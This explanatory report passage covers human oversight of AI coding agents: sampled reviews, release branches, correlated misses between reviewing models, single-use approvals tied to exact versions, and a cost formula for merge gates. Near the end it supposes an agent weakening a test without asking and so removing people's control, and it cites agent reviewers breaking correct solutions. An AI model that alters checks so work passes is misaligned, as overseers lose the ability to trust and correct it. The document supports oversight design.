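In 20 reviews, people catch three times as many faults by choosing changes with the risk model as by choosing at random. But the project still lets through 2.4 faulty changes per 100 decided, compared with 1 if people read every change. Whether five times the output justifies the extra faults depends on how much harm they do.

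The random sample is meant to check the risk model. It catches few faults itself, and includes one or both of the two unflagged faults on only about one day in five. Over 20 days, people read 200 changes that the model rated safe. If they find no faults, the rate of noticeable faults among such changes is probably below 1.5%. If they find ten, the model is missing far more faults than the team assumed. Using those reviews for the next-riskiest changes would probably catch more faults, but the team would learn nothing about the changes that the model rates safest.

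Many practitioners favor this kind of policy. Agarwal and colleagues collected blog posts and online discussions about code review, and used language models to help analyze a sample of 3,100. They hypothesize that holding back only important changes shortens the wait for review, while holding back every change lengthens it. They say this still needs testing because their sources are opinions rather than measurements.

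A risk model that assesses each change separately can still miss faults that arise when changes are combined. In the price cache example from Xia and colleagues, both changes could look safe on their own.

### Checking releases instead of every merge

People can catch some of those faults by checking the combined program. Agents can merge into the main branch without waiting for approval if a person approves each version on a separate release branch before users get it. Lin suggested such a branch for Cursor's system, but with an agent making the repairs. At MewDesign, which makes an AI design tool, agents can merge changes for testing after a person approves them, but only people can release anything to customers.

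With a release branch, the number of approvals depends on how often the project releases, not on how many changes agents make. A person could spend an hour each afternoon trying out the address book, searching for two people called Adam and checking the invitations. They wouldn't read 100 changes in that hour, so they would still rely on tests for anything they can't see.

A release branch protects users better than it protects the project. An unreleased version can't send email to customers, but if an agent changes `find` in the morning, other agents may have built on it by the afternoon. A release branch therefore works best with earlier human approval for the few changes that many others will depend on.

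### When agents review other agents' changes

People can approve changes they haven't read, so the argument is also wrong to assume that requiring approval keeps unread changes out. Developers already take shortcuts when they have too much to review, and the practitioners in Agarwal and colleagues' sources often describe reviewers who start to skim as the load grows. Agents can at least read every change, and more of them can start work when the queue gets longer.

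How much a second reviewer adds depends on whether the reviewers miss the same faults. Suppose each of two reviewers misses 20% of faults. If their misses are independent, both miss 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%. If they always miss the same ones, both miss 20% and the second reviewer is useless. In between, the share that both miss is

*m*² + *c* × *m* × (1 − *m*)

where *m* is the share that each misses and *c* is the correlation between their misses, from 0 for independent to 1 for identical.

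*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) provides data for estimating *c*. Song planted 150 errors in code, tutorials and presentation scripts that Claude Opus 4.6 had written. In one run, the same model found 56 in a fresh session, and GPT-5.4 found 64. The two models missed 65 of the same errors, compared with about 54 if their misses had been independent. This gives a correlation of about 0.3. In the example above, two such reviewers would together miss about 9% of faults, which is worse than 4% but much better than 20%.

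Reviews from two Claude sessions found 64 errors between them, while one review from Claude and one from GPT-5.4 found 85. But the mixed pair wasn't significantly better than two GPT-5.4 reviews, so the benefit may come partly from GPT-5.4 being the better reviewer. The results also varied a lot, with Claude finding only 37 and 29 errors in two other runs. Only a third of the material was code, on which Claude's reviews were slightly more accurate overall than GPT-5.4's.

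Agents share errors when writing code, too. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) had agents write 48 working versions of a program that decides whether to launch a missile interceptor, using different models and programming languages. At least two versions failed together on 429 of a million test inputs, compared with about 115 expected if their failures were independent. Many versions made the same geometric mistake. They needed the smallest circle containing three points but calculated the circle passing through all three, which can be larger.

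Ron and colleagues then combined the programs in groups of three and let the majority decide. The average number of failures fell from 387 to 131. Much of this drop came from outvoting one program that had failed 10,469 times. About two-thirds of the groups never failed. The others failed about 416 times on average, presumably because two of their three programs shared a fault, which voting can't correct.

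Better models may not solve this. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models tend to agree more when they are wrong, though it tested them on multiple-choice questions and predictions about résumés, not code. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) therefore argues for checking code against an outside specification rather than relying on a reviewing model's judgment. This helps only where the specification is clear. Ron and colleagues traced many of the shared faults to hard or ambiguous parts of their specification.

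Agent reviewers can also make good code worse. *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) had one model write solutions to 116 programming problems and another review them. The reviewer couldn't run the code and had to return a final version. The table shows how many solutions passed the tests.

| Author | No review | Claude Opus 4.7 reviews | GPT-5.5 reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
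| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 91.4% | 82.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 89.7% | 84.5% |

When GPT-5.5 reviewed Claude's work, it repaired 3 solutions and broke 13. Using a different model as reviewer is therefore not enough; it also has to be good compared with the author. A real project could prevent some of this damage by running its tests after the review and by limiting the reviewer to comments.

False alarms are a particular problem if rejected changes go to a person. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026) cites a test in which twelve models reviewed matching pairs of correct and faulty chip designs. All but one missed at most 3.5% of the faulty designs, but they rejected between 2% and 59% of the correct ones. On the day with 100 changes, a reviewing agent that wrongly rejected 30% of the 95 correct changes would send about 29 of them to people who have time for 20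 reviews.

### Control without reading the code

People can control software without reading its code, contrary to the argument's last premise. A test that searches for two contacts called Adam checks that `find` still returns both, whichever agent rewrites it, and nobody has to read the new version. If a sandbox has no access to email, agents can't contact customers from it, whatever code they write.

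Ferris and Bonilla's comparison with compilers also shows how long it can take to replace reading code with other checks. FORTRAN appeared in 1957, but the correctness proof they list dates from 1967, the standard test programs from 1973 and the fully verified compiler from 2009. In 2011, researchers were still finding bugs in C compilers by giving several of them the same random programs and comparing the results.

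A method from 1998 seems the most useful for agents. It checks each translation of a program against the original, so nobody has to trust the translator. To check an agent's code the same way, a person needs an exact statement of what the code should do, such as "`find` returns every contact whose name contains the text", but most requests are vaguer than that.

In Ferris and Bonilla's case study of a healthcare practice, the woman in charge approved plans, lasting lessons for the agents, and everything that went into production. File permissions and the system's design prevented the agents from accessing real patient data, so this limit didn't depend on the agents following instructions.

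She used agents as reviewers in three ways. One examined each change in a fresh session. Others audited larger parts of the system from time to time. For difficult decisions, she put the same question to models from several companies, which answered without seeing each other's responses. The first two kinds of reviewer ran on Claude models, as did the agents that wrote the code, so they may have had the same blind spots.

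Ferris and Bonilla compared the checks that had built up over six months with 84 items from four security references, and found checks for 69 of the items. This doesn't show how well the checks worked, and several of the project's other checks, including those for backups, gave false reassurance. The most damaging fault was in a monitor that misclassified long-running jobs as failures and repeatedly tried to repair them, which disrupted the practice's operations.

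These failures suggest four questions to ask about any check that replaces reading:

- Does it test the result itself, or only a sign that usually goes with it?
- Is there evidence that it ran?
- Do missing results stay visible?
- How much harm can it do if it is wrong?

A check that only confirms a backup file exists fails on the first question. A better one would restore the backup and count the contacts in it.

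The case shows that someone can control chosen properties of a system without reading its code, but not that this works as well as reading it. People only write tests for requirements they have thought of. Someone who reads the new `find` might notice that it now includes archived contacts, even if they weren't looking for this. That is another reason to keep reading a random sample.

### Approval for one exact version

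Approval gives no control if the code changes afterwards. Suppose a person approves an agent's change to `find`, and the agent then adds a commit to fix a failing test. The pull request may still look approved, but nobody has approved its current contents.

*Loop Engineering* (Pang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes how MewDesign, where all its authors work, prevents this. Each approval records who gave it, what it permits, where it applies and the exact version of the code. It can be used only once and becomes invalid as soon as the code changes. Test results count only for the version that was tested. People approve the plan before an agent writes code, then the exact version that goes to the test system, and finally the release.

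An audit covered five pull requests that needed approval for testing. Three went to the test system, where agents confirmed that the right version was running instead of relying on the message that accepted the request. The other two stopped before merging. A later commit to one of the first three invalidated its earlier approval and test results. The automated tests for the new commit referred to an outdated state of the project, so the reviewing agent stopped instead of accepting them.

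In that case, the agents took 8 hours and 59 minutes to get from a plan to a confirmed test version, and for almost four of those hours the work was waiting for a person. About two hours of that wait occurred because the person's first reply contained the approval phrase along with other text, and the system accepts only the exact phrase. Strict rules make approvals unambiguous, but an approval button would have done the same without the delay.

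This is a single case, and the system's main designer carried out the audit. MewDesign's method would also need changes for a much busier project, because its agents stop if the branch they are merging into has changed since the approval. At Cursor's peak, the main branch changed every few seconds, so almost every approval would have expired before anyone could use it. A busy project could instead cancel an approval only when the changed code affects the approved files.

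Another weakness Pang and colleagues mention is that their agents write to GitHub through a person's account, so the public record doesn't reliably show which comments came from a person and which from an agent. That is awkward for a system built around human approval. CodeCrew, a tool for running several agents on GitHub, avoids this by giving each agent its own account. According to CodeCrew's *Your coding agents, working as a crew on GitHub*, the author and the reviewer can have different accounts, and the tool then merges a change only if the reviewer's account has approved it. It also checks that the automated tests have passed and that people have settled any questions reserved for them.

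Separate accounts stop an agent from approving its own work, much as Squad stops the author of a rejected change from revising it. But both accounts can run the same model, so the reviewer may miss the same errors the author made. The account name identifies only which account acted, not which model it ran. CodeCrew lists the model assigned to each role in a separate table and recommends a different model for the reviewer, but it gives no figures on how many faults this catches.

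### Few merge gates or many

A merge gate is worth its cost if

*p* × *q* × (*L* − *E*) > *W*

Requiring human approval before a merge is worthwhile if it saves more repair time than reading and waiting take. Suppose 5% of changes are faulty, reviewers notice 80% of faults, and a repair takes three hours after the merge but half an hour before it. Approval then saves 0.05 × 0.8 × 2.5 hours, or six minutes, per change on average, so it isn't worthwhile if reading and waiting take longer than that. If a fault would destroy data that takes 200 hours to restore, approval saves about eight hours per change.

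The argument for few gates is that *W* is large and *L* is small when agents can repair faults within minutes. OpenAI's team made human review optional for this reason, and Cursor removed its integrator because so much work was waiting for it. The argument is convincing for faults that show up quickly, such as code that doesn't compile.

The case against is that *L* grows the longer a fault goes unnoticed, and can become very large if the program has already acted on it. There is little evidence on how long agents' faults stay hidden. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) cites a finding that developers change agent-written code less often than human-written code, but that a larger share of those changes are corrections. This could mean that more faults are missed at first, or just that people avoid improving code they don't know.

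The formula also leaves out what reviewers learn from reviewing. Agarwal and colleagues describe a vicious circle in which people who skim changes understand the program less, which makes their next reviews worse. Each skipped review therefore slightly lowers *q* for later ones. At Meta, Adams and colleagues consider this loss acceptable for now because the changes RADAR approves differ from those people usually review, but they warn that this may not last as RADAR takes on more.

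*Rethinking Software Engineering for Agentic AI Systems* (Alenezi, 2026) describes some contrary evidence from an experiment with 151 professional developers. Those who extended code that others had written with AI help were not significantly slower or worse at it than those who extended code written without it. But the original developers had worked with an assistant, so at least one person had followed how each program was written.

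A project can therefore use few gates overall and still require them where *L* is high. In the address book, gates would cover changes to what `find` returns, code that deletes contacts and anything that sends email. They should also cover the tests. If people rely on tests instead of reading the code, an agent that can weaken a test without asking can remove people's control without touching the program. Similarly, at Meta, RADAR won't merge changes without a person if they come from standard agent instructions with the word "test" in their name.
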